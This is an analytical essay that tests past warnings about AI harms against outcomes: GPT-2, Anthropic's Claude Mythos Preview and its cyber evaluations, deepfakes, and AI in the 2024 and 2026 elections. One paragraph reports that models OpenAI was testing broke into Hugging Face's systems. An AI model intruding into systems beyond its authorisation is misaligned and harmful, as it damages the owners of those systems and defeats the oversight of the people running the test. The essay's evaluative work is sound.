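Once anyone could download the full model, OpenAI's delay could no longer prevent its misuse, although it may have left people a little more wary. The 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, and Cornell's readers found it almost as credible as the full model (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91). But by then would-be misusers also had other models to choose from, so GPT-2's absence from later abuse does not show that a text generator of that quality was harmless.

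The main evidence about the misuses OpenAI listed, taken as a whole, is Clark's statement that "everything we listed here happened". He gave no counts or examples, and he was judging his own forecast. He did fault it on timing and severity, when leaving that out would have made his original view look better. He also pointed out that the most disruptive use of language models so far was probably one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade web content for money.

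Two invented forecasts show how much the score depends on the choice of reading. A forecaster who said in February 2019 that GPT-2 itself had a 90 percent chance of causing large-scale harm within a year would have a terrible Brier score of 0.81. One who gave a 90 percent chance that people would use some language model in all four ways by mid-2024 would score 0.01 if Clark is right. OpenAI gave neither probability, so it deserves neither score.

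Clark explains the bad timing by saying that he and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. Solaiman and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2019, warning that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models and that they could not predict when. Their long report was a better forecast than the announcement, but far fewer people read it.

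Clark also doubts that withholding could have worked for long. By one estimate GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and he calculated that the same training cost about $250 five years later. He concluded that people in his field can often foresee what a technology will make possible but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, how widespread it will be and how severe.

The people who dismissed GPT-2 as a toy were also wrong. OpenAI's worry about harm was premature, but in the announcement it correctly predicted that performance would keep improving with more computing power and data. GPT-3 and ChatGPT came from enlarging and refining the same kind of system.

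### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a programme that gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large organisations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that was 27 years old.

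Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences "could be severe". It too avoided the words "too dangerous to release", but commentators again described the model that way. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) said the company had decided the model was too dangerous for the public, and called the company's supporting examples "hair-raising anecdotes".

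The comparison with GPT-2 appeared within about a day. On 8 April, surprisetalk (2026) posted a 2019 article from the online magazine Slate on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter found the hype tiresome and wanted a compilation of such moments. The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed at OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, but argued that Anthropic had real evidence this time. The programmer Simon Willison called the risks credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

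GPT-2 came up again in July, after OpenAI reported that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), a researcher who had found the GPT-2 warning overblown in 2019 treated the new report as more of the same publicity, aimed at investors. He accepted that the intrusion showed remarkable skill. GPT-2 had become a reason to doubt the significance of something that had already happened, although a failed prediction is little evidence about how significant a later event is.

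### What later tests and events showed

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview the same month and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The exercise has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network was small and weakly protected, with nobody defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

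In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen tests. Most of them measured how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that skill Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. After its release, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above 2025 levels in April and 262 percent above them in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four mistaken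 reports. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's claims were more than hype, though the evidence was weaker for the model's skill at finding flaws.

The AI Security Institute's second exercise, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not finish it in the institute's first tests because it got stuck on the exercise's ordinary IT systems. Epoch AI records another result from the institute, in which the version that Anthropic's partners received finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and no other model finished it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind on Epoch AI's combined measure, at two to three months ahead of the trend.

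These results show what models can do in tests, and most of the evidence from outside the laboratory is about flaws found rather than harm done. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them serious by the model's own estimate. Models did break into a real company, Hugging Face, but during OpenAI's own test, so the incident is weak evidence of what criminals would do. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Epoch AI gave no probability, and nobody can check the forecast until the abilities are widely available.

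The precautions also make a lack of harm hard to interpret, as with Y2K. Anthropic reported the flaws it described in April to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement. It promised to withhold the details of many other flaws until they were fixed. If few attacks follow, the head start for defenders may be part of the reason.

### Was GPT-2 a sound reason to dismiss the 2026 warning?

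The GPT-2 episode was a weak reason to doubt that Mythos Preview could do what Anthropic described. In 2019 OpenAI listed harms it could imagine but had tested few of them. In 2026 Anthropic pointed to specific flaws in named software, some of which the makers had already confirmed and fixed, and a government body tested the model within weeks. Sceptics could check these claims directly, so they had much less need to guess from an earlier case.

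An example with invented numbers shows how little a single case should count. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *s* successes in *n* cases. With no cases, it gives one half. If a sceptic counts GPT-2 as one case in which a lab's alarming claim about a withheld model was unsound, the estimated chance that the next such claim is sound falls to one third. Now suppose an independent test has a 90 percent chance of finding a clear advance if Anthropic's claim is sound, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. After such a finding, the estimate rises from 33 percent to 82 percent. A commenter had reason for some suspicion on 8 April, but much less by the end of the month.

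GPT-2 is more useful as a guide to the harm. Clark's review suggests that serious misuse would come later than the warning implied, through newer models that are easier to use, and would do less damage than people feared. The first months after Anthropic's announcement are consistent with this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. But public versions of such models have safeguards that restrict their use for hacking, and Anthropic gave the strongest ones only to vetted users. The harm Anthropic warned about depended on people getting these abilities without such limits, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about what would happen if they did.

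The two cases also differ in who would do the harm. For spammers and propagandists, GPT-2 was a clumsy substitute for cheap human writing. Finding and exploiting software flaws has always required rare and expensive skill. Criminals and governments already pay for that skill, so there is existing demand for a model that supplies it. That is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than the one that followed GPT-2, though one earlier case isn't enough to estimate how much shorter.

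## Early warnings about deepfakes, 2017 to 2020

The alarm about deepfakes began in December 2017. On 11 December, Samantha Cole, a journalist at the technology site Motherboard, reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had posted pornographic videos in which software replaced the performers' faces with those of famous women. Over the next two years, senators, academics and other journalists worried more that the software could disrupt elections. They were right that it would improve and spread. But the election disasters they described did not happen when they expected, while the abuse Cole had reported kept growing.

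Deepfakes are made by training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on many pictures of a face until it can draw that face with new expressions. Some systems train two networks together. One produces fakes, the other is trained to distinguish them from real pictures, and both improve. A program called FakeApp soon let people without programming skills swap faces. *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, describes a New York Times reporter who used it to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only "semi-realistic". Celebrities were easy targets because so many pictures of them were already online.

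### From pornography to elections

In February 2018 Aviv Ovadya, a technologist known for predicting the fake-news crisis of 2016, warned of an "infocalypse" and asked what would happen "when anyone can make it appear as if anything has happened". BuzzFeed News' *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* described the possible consequences as worse than foreign meddling in elections, but gave no date for them. That spring BuzzFeed and the filmmaker Jordan Peele made a fake video of Barack Obama swearing about Donald Trump and revealed the trick at the end. The video got more than 14 million views, according to Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), *Deepfakes and Disinformation*.

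Chesney and Citron's article, posted in July 2018, covered harms to individuals, including sexual abuse and sabotage at work, as well as harms to diplomacy and war. On elections, they argued that the danger was greatest just before a vote, when a fake could spread before the candidate had time to disprove it and voters could not change their votes afterward. They gave the 2017 French election as a near miss. Russian hackers released stolen and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, but did so early enough for his team and the press to find the flaws. Chesney and Citron wrote that well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but they set no deadline, so an election that passed without such a fake could not count against their prediction.

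Other warnings named the 2020 US election. In December 2018 The Washington Times (2018) reported that senators of both parties expected Vladimir Putin or another hostile actor to use deepfakes "to throw the 2020 presidential election cycle into chaos". Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, was more careful the next month. According to Coda Story, his agencies expected Russia, China and Iran to meddle in 2020 but were only "concerned" about deepfakes. In September 2019 Paul Barrett of New York University predicted that deepfakes would show candidates "saying and doing things they never said or did", as Common Dreams' *New Report Warns of Deepfakes and Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2019) put it. NYU Stern's own summary, *Disinformation and the 2020 Election*, was milder, referring to the "potential to undermine political candidates".

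John Feffer, a foreign-policy analyst whom Common Dreams also quoted, made the most precise prediction. He noted that the election would be on 3 November 2020 and wrote, "The video drops on November 2." Feffer gave no probability and was probably sketching a scenario, but anyone who took him literally could see by 3 November that he was wrong. Farid described almost the same scenario before the 2024 election.

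### The cocktail wager of 2018

In June 2018 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that a group of researchers were betting on whether, by the end of that year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The winners would get cocktails. Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) reprinted part of the story. Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, arranged the bet, according to The Daily Beast. He thought the financial motive for such a video was obvious, which made him wonder, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

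The bet's terms excluded the Obama video, which had several times the required views, because Obama was not a candidate and the video itself disclosed that it was fake. They would also have excluded a convincing fake of a company boss or a film star. The published terms did not specify which platforms' views counted or who had to do the debunking, which hardly matters when friends are betting drinks but would matter with serious money at stake.

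No such video has been reported, so those who had bet against one won. In December, Hwang wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (2018) that deepfakes had made no appearance in the US midterms. He bet that they "won't make a significant appearance in the 2020 elections either".

Anyone who took the "yes" side at roughly equal stakes in effect gave the event at least a 50 percent chance, which earned a Brier score of 0.25 or worse when it didn't happen. But people bet cocktails for fun, and losing was weak evidence about the longer run. Someone who thought such a video had an even chance of appearing within five years, with the same chance each month until it did, should have given only about 7 percent to the second half of 2018. She could therefore have expected to lose the bet without being any less worried about deepfakes.

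### The quiet election of 2020

Hwang also won his second bet. Deepfakes had played "little more than a cameo" as the 2020 vote approached, according to commentary that cited a report by CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. The centre's researchers thought skilled propagandists avoided deepfakes because they did not want to be traced, and because a tailored fake takes time and data to make.

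Cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI, were also good enough to deceive people. Hwang gave two examples in *Deepfakes* (May 2020), a paper for a NATO-accredited centre. People had slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her look drunk. Others had shared a photograph of a Somali woman as a picture of Congresswoman Ilhan Omar, though it was taken four years before Omar was born. During the 2020 presidential campaign, a viral video seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a hidden wire at a debate, but *Meme Warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) explained that the supposed wire was a crease in his shirt. By contrast, a state-of-the-art deepfake could need eight processors costing several thousand dollars each.

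The warnings may have prevented some harm, because Facebook, Twitter and Reddit all adopted rules against deceptive deepfakes before the vote. But the success of the cheap fakes makes it more likely that propagandists had little use for deepfakes. One early case suggests that their use was modest. NATO StratCom COE (2019) described a fake online profile for a "Katie Jones", with a computer-generated face, whose invitations several well-connected people accepted. Nobody knows who made the profile or whether it achieved anything.

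Some people dismissed the threat before the 2020 US election. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", arguing that people had heard so much about them that nobody would be fooled. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes: Think Again* disputed his view and Hwang's. After the vote, the security company Malwarebytes wrote of a "spectacular fizzling out of the deepfake hype train", and the only example its writer could recall was a fake of Congressman Matt Gaetz that looked like an old PlayStation game. Hwang had not been consistent. He had co-written an article headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed among the alarming headlines of 2020.

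### Where the harm went: sexual images

In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 deepfake videos online. According to Discover's *Deepfakes*, 96 percent were pornographic, leaving fewer than 600 others. A month before the 2020 US election, NPR correspondent Temple-Raston reported that the huge problem was the use of women's likenesses in sexual material. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told her that fakes had first hurt people at a "grassroots level", as revenge on a spouse or partner.

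Chesney and Citron's article opens with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that made her appear to tear up the US Constitution. They thought three things had limited the harm: the genuine picture was easy to find, journalists were paying attention, and the fake was poor. The first two protect a presidential candidate well, but they don't protect a private woman whose former partner puts her face into a pornographic video. The video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

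People often mix up different kinds of figures for recent years, such as estimates and counts. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the reviewers defined "sexualised". The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, publishes a count instead. Its analysts found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. They may have searched harder in the second year, but that is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise.

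Report counts can be far more misleading. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Amazon sent the great majority of the 2025 reports after it found child sexual abuse images in data it had collected to train its AI systems. The 2025 total therefore mostly reflects how carefully Amazon checked its data, and is poor evidence of how many new images people made with AI.

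The fakes are also hard to remove. Farid helped to build PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises copies of known abuse images. He told Scientific American that it works fairly well when the same pictures of real children circulate repeatedly, but that someone using AI "can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". This shows the limits of Hwang's 2020 forecast that simple face swaps would become less of a threat as they spread, because each new example helps to train detectors. The forecast is reasonable for disinformation, which was his subject, but detection does much less for the woman in a sexual deepfake, because the harm to her comes from other people looking at it.

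### Where the harm went: fraud

Bateman wrote in a 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, that deepfakes could also cause financial harm and that the first public cases of fraud and extortion had just appeared. His work had grown out of private meetings about protecting elections.

The recorded cases vary widely in size:

- In June 2024 a YouTube stream with a fake Elon Musk took more than $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours by promising to double people's deposits, according to DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024).
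- Another victim lost $50,000 to a romance scam with a false Musk, Fortune (2024) reported.
- A woman in Guelph, Ontario, lost $14,000 after clicking on an advertisement that seemed to feature the YouTube star MrBeast. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1485* calls it a "purported" deepfake.
- An 86-year-old Canadian lost more than $900,000 in a scam that used a fake of Prime Minister Mark Carney, according to a CTV News report that Ahmed (2026), in *The Deepfake Watchlist*, summarised.
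- Hong Kong police said in 2024 that an employee had paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants were fakes.

Totals are much less reliable. Miyachi (2026), in *Deepfakes Year in Review*, cites an estimate that the number of deepfakes online rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 1,500%". But a sixteenfold rise over two years is fourfold each year, or 300 percent annual growth. He also gives 179 reported cases for the first quarter of 2025, 19 percent more than in all of 2024, and fraud losses above $200 million for the same quarter. Even if all 179 cases were frauds, the average loss would be over $1 million, so either a few very large thefts make up most of the total or the two figures count different things. Ahmed and Miyachi both work for companies that sell deepfake detection.

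A rise in reported cases can also mean that police and reporters have started to ask whether AI was involved. The individual losses are good evidence that the harm is real, but neither they nor Miyachi's totals can show how fast it is growing.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron also predicted that someone caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake, and that people would find the denial more believable the more they had heard about deepfakes. They called this harm the liar's dividend, and it doesn't require a deepfake. If they were right, warnings about deepfakes help cause this harm, whereas a self-defeating warning helps prevent the harm it predicts.

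The usual example is the *Access Hollywood* tape, a 2005 recording, made public during the 2016 campaign, in which Donald Trump said that he could grope women without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting the Threat of Deepfakes in Politics* recounts that Trump first apologised and later suggested the tape was fake. The example fits the theory poorly because The New York Times reported his doubts about the tape in November 2017, before Cole's first story on deepfakes, so public education about them cannot have made his denial more believable. He had also already apologised and won the election, and there is no sign that he gained from the denial. The case shows only that a politician may deny a real recording without any help from AI.

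Garbage Day's *The Drag Deepfake Conundrum* describes a case that comes closer to Chesney and Citron's prediction. A video of a drag show went viral among people who called it evidence that gay and transgender people prey on children, then went viral again because other users insisted it was a deepfake. The footage was real and came from an event that two mothers had organised for themselves and other parents. People doubted a genuine recording because they had heard of deepfakes, but the doubters were strangers, not liars avoiding blame. The performers still received death threats.

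### A philosopher's reply to the alarm

Joshua Habgood-Coote answered the gloomier predictions in a 2023 paper, *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. He argued that people can learn from recordings partly because of social norms for making and sharing them, so better forgery tools alone do not destroy that knowledge. He also noted that photographers have long manipulated pictures, and criticised proposed remedies for relying too much on technology. He accepted that deepfakes were a problem, but saw them as part of a wider problem with how societies organise knowledge.

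The 2020 election fits his argument well. Crude fakes spread because people wanted to believe them, and journalists exposed them by finding the originals. But the argument is about what the public can know, and a sexual deepfake can do harm without deceiving anyone. Fraud does deceive people, but a pensioner watching a fake prime minister alone has no newsroom to check the recording for her. *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (Freethought Blogs, 2023) quotes a similar essay that did mention the harassment of women. That essay's claim that the harms of manipulated media "have not been epistemic" was still too strong, because every victim of the Musk stream lost money by believing something false.

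### Scoring a warning that names the wrong victims

A forecaster can give one probability for a technology and a separate one for harm to each group of victims. Suppose that in January 2018 she made three forecasts for the end of 2020: a 90 percent chance that people without programming skills could make face-swap videos, 60 percent that a fake of a candidate would meet the terms of the cocktail wager, and 20 percent that more than 10,000 pornographic deepfakes would be online. The first and third happened, and the second apparently did not. Her Brier scores are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.64. The average is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50 percent each time, because her errors about the victims outweighed her accurate forecast about the technology.

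A forecaster can address errors of timing by giving the probability that the same event will happen by each of several dates. In this invented example, the harm first happens in 2023.

| Deadline | Did it happen by then? | Early alarmist | Score | Sceptic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| End of 2022 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| End of 2024 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.9801 |
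| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.33 |

The sceptic looks far better until the end of 2022 but ends up with twice the alarmist's error. This result depends on the deadlines chosen, and adding 2018 and 2019 would have helped the sceptic. Forecasters therefore have to fix the events, victims and deadlines before anyone knows the outcome. Hwang and his friends did that in 2018, but the only victims they considered were candidates.

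## Predictions and outcomes in the 2024 elections and the 2026 midterms

In 2020 propagandists had good reason to ignore deepfakes, because a convincing one took costly processors and a lot of time. By late 2023 anyone could clone a politician's voice in minutes for a few dollars, and more than 60 countries were due to hold national elections the following year. That made 2024 a fairer test of the warnings, since poor technology could no longer explain a lack of harm. AI fakes were a small part of the false material documented that year. The US midterms of November 2026 were another test, with better tools and fewer professional fact-checkers on social media. American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale, but nobody has good evidence of how many votes that changed.

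### What people predicted for 2024

The most quoted warning came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. In January 2024 it ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict. The ranking was based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, who rated how severe each risk would be over the next two years. These ratings were not probabilities, and the Forum named no event that would show whether the experts had been right.

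American officials said even less about outcomes. In February 2024, FBI director Christopher Wray said that the country would face more adversaries than before, moving faster and helped by new technology. His prediction was likely to come true whether or not AI affected the result. In September, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that AI had sped up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

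In a late 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 58 percent of American adults also thought AI tools would increase the spread of false information during the 2024 campaign. But hardly anyone had used these tools in earlier campaigns, so a few dozen fakes would have been enough to make that prediction true.

Some of the fear came from a recent case. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. The recording was the closest example yet of the well-timed fake that Chesney and Citron had described in 2018. But the race was close and his party could easily have lost anyway, so the case shows that someone was willing to try the tactic but gives little evidence about whether it works.

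### The sceptics' prediction

Some researchers predicted that AI would matter less than people feared. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation in October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded to fears that AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that more false content would matter little because most people see very little misinformation and the minority who seek it out already have plenty. They also expected better quality to add little, since propagandists could already use photo editors and often didn't bother. They added that a tailored message still has to reach its intended reader, and that there was little evidence that tailoring persuades people.

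Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached the same view by looking at the propagandist's costs. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, they predicted that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation. They defended that prediction after the 2024 election in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

A propagandist who wants a false video of a candidate can use AI instead of hiring an editor or a voice actor. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that hiring one would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars for any of the deceptive fakes they studied. She still needs accounts with many followers, an advertising budget, or a celebrity who will share the video, and those cost as much as before. Most people who see the video already agree with its message, so it competes with other videos for the attention of the same partisans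 and reaches few undecided voters. She may not even need good editing. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

This argument is good but has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where both parties can already reach voters. It probably applies less well to a mayoral election in a town with no newspaper. It assumes that the propagandist wants to change what people believe, but some fakes are meant only to keep people from voting. It also concerns one message sent to many people, so it doesn't cover a program that argues with each voter separately.

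None of these sceptics gave a probability, and "overblown" is about as vague as "tsunami". But a deepfake that visibly decided one major election in 2024 would have proved them wrong, whereas no outcome could have refuted the Forum's ranking.

### What the counts found

Kapoor and Narayanan coded every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, kept its own list of election deepfakes. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, looked for AI-made items that went viral. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected false claims of every kind about the US election and recorded which ones involved AI.

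| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI use in elections worldwide, from WIRED's database | 78 cases, 39 of them with no deceptive intent |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes about 2024 elections worldwide, collected from September 2023 | 133 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI-made items in the British, French and EU elections | 27, of which 16 were in Britain |
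| News Literacy Project | False claims about the 2024 US election | About 6 percent of nearly 1,000 involved AI |

The News Literacy Project's figure of 6 percent is the most informative because it has a denominator. The totals of 78 and 133 are harder to interpret because nobody said beforehand how many would be large for a year of elections around the world. People who wanted to mislead voters had AI available but mostly used other methods. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. One fact-checker in India reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

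All four counts give a clip seen by a few hundred people the same weight as one seen by millions, so the share of claims doesn't measure the share of what voters saw. Measuring that would require the platforms' own viewing figures, which outside researchers seldom get.

Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the cases were not deceptive, but they judged each case by its apparent intent, so a case could count as non-deceptive and still do harm. In 19 of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI to campaign, the aim seemed to be better campaign material. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. But the non-deceptive half also includes chatbots that gave wrong answers to sincere questions about voting. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place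 on a chatbot's advice can lose her vote even if no one meant to deceive her, and the researchers say that not all of the non-deceptive content was benign.

The database also included four scams that used fake politicians to steal money. Without those, 39 of 74 cases were not deceptive, which is still about half.

The Turing Institute's researchers found no evidence that the viral items changed any result, and found that exposure was concentrated among people who already agreed with the content, as the argument about demand predicts. They also reported harms unrelated to who won, such as confusion over whether genuine content was real.

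### The Biden robocall

The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a robocall that reached New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary in January. In it, a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people got the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, arranged it and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million and ruled that existing robocall law covers AI-generated voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

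Kramer told reporters he had done it to alert people to the danger of AI, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was telling the truth, he carried out the most famous AI attack on the 2024 election as a warning, and so created the evidence for his own warning.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the case had little to do with AI, since the call was a fixed recording that a human impersonator could have made. That is correct, and the FCC enforced rules against such calls long before voice cloning. They also doubt that the call had much effect, because a voter would have to believe that the president was personally phoning her. This argument is weaker, because American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, so a voter only had to think that Biden's campaign had sent one.

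The call also shows a gap in the argument about demand, because it targeted Biden's supporters, who had good reason to trust his voice, and asked them to stay home rather than change their minds. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, so the call didn't change the result, but nobody has shown how many people it kept at home.

### Harms outside the counts

Researchers can only count the fakes that people notice and report. Many people get political material through private messages, which outsiders cannot search. Michigan Public described a trader in Jaipur, India, whose friends forwarded him AI-made memes during the 2024 campaign. Databases built from news reports will contain very few of those. Counts can also be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had recorded a video with a hired actor as AI-made. A good fake that nobody recognised would be missing from every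 list, though one that swung a national election would probably have drawn somebody's attention afterwards.

The counts don't measure effects on votes either. In Indonesia, the political party Golkar posted a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Few viewers can have thought he was alive, so the video deceived almost nobody, but it may still have persuaded some. Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, won the presidency with Golkar's support. He had also softened his image with an AI-generated cartoon avatar. He could have won for many reasons, and a count of fakes can't show whether the avatar was one of them.

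Romania's presidential election is a better example of what a count of AI-generated content can miss. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate who had come first. The alleged manipulation was mainly about distribution, through networks of accounts and paid influencers, so a list of deepfakes would include little of it. The case complicates both sides' arguments. Manipulation did upset a national election, as the alarmed had feared, but it did so through distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan had said was the important route.

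Safeguards could also have kept the counts low, which would make some of the warnings self-defeating. PolitiFact counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in campaigns, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign. However, the prevalence of cheap fakes suggests that these measures did not prevent much misinformation. Propagandists held back by rules against AI content could have switched to editing software that the rules did not cover and misled people just as well. The robocall ruling is a likely exception, because it made clear that anyone planning a similar call could be fined.

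### AI advertising in 2026

In the 2024 campaign the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on ads made with AI. The figures usually given for 2026 are successive tallies of $80 million, $137 million and $187 million, and at least the first two come from the same group.

The Wesleyan Media Project raised its total for spending on AI-generated ads from at least $19.7 million in May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) to just under $80 million in September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and $137 million in mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the details of the October total in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported the highest figure, $187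 million, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| Published | Ads | Spending | Share of ads from Republican side | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | At least $19.7 million | 70% | 48% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 15 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 27% | Greenwood |
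| 12 November | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given | Deck |

Press coverage made the growth look more sudden than it was. On 6 October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, by the project's directors (Franz and Ridout, 2026), gave a figure close to the September tally. Ten days later the new total was out, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) covered AI ads on that scale. A reader could have concluded that campaigns had spent $57 million on AI ads in ten days, when the increase had taken about six weeks.

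Part of the growth was real. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in May that 20 of the 33 ads had first run since the start of April. Campaigns also spend far more in the last weeks before an election. According to the project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), advertisers in Iowa's Senate race spent $42 million in early October and $65 million in the following two weeks.

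Part of the increase came from better searching. In May the researchers relied mostly on disclaimers and news reports, and their own coders had only just started watching for AI images. By September the coders had flagged many more ads, which the team then confirmed. This probably explains some of the fall in the share of ads with a disclaimer, from 48 to 27 percent, because a search that starts with disclaimers finds ads that have them. The percentages may therefore overstate how much more secretive campaigns became.

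All the Wesleyan tallies are minimums, because no federal rule requires ads to label their use of AI, and that use can go unnoticed. The spending amounts are estimates by AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising.

The $187 million is harder to trace. Deck credits a story by Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not say who added up the money. A late rush could easily account for another $50 million, but it less easily explains the Republican share. If the October list was 81 percent Republican, advertisers would have had to add about 200 ads, all of them Republican, in under four weeks to raise that share to 90 percent. More likely, the 90 percent measures something else, such as spending, or a different group did the counting.

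Deck also reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That ratio is right if the 2024 figure is, but the Wesleyan researchers called their AI tracking "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so they probably searched less carefully in 2024. If they missed 99 percent of the AI ads that year, the true 2024 total would be about $5 million, and spending would still have grown more than 35-fold. Spending clearly rose, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

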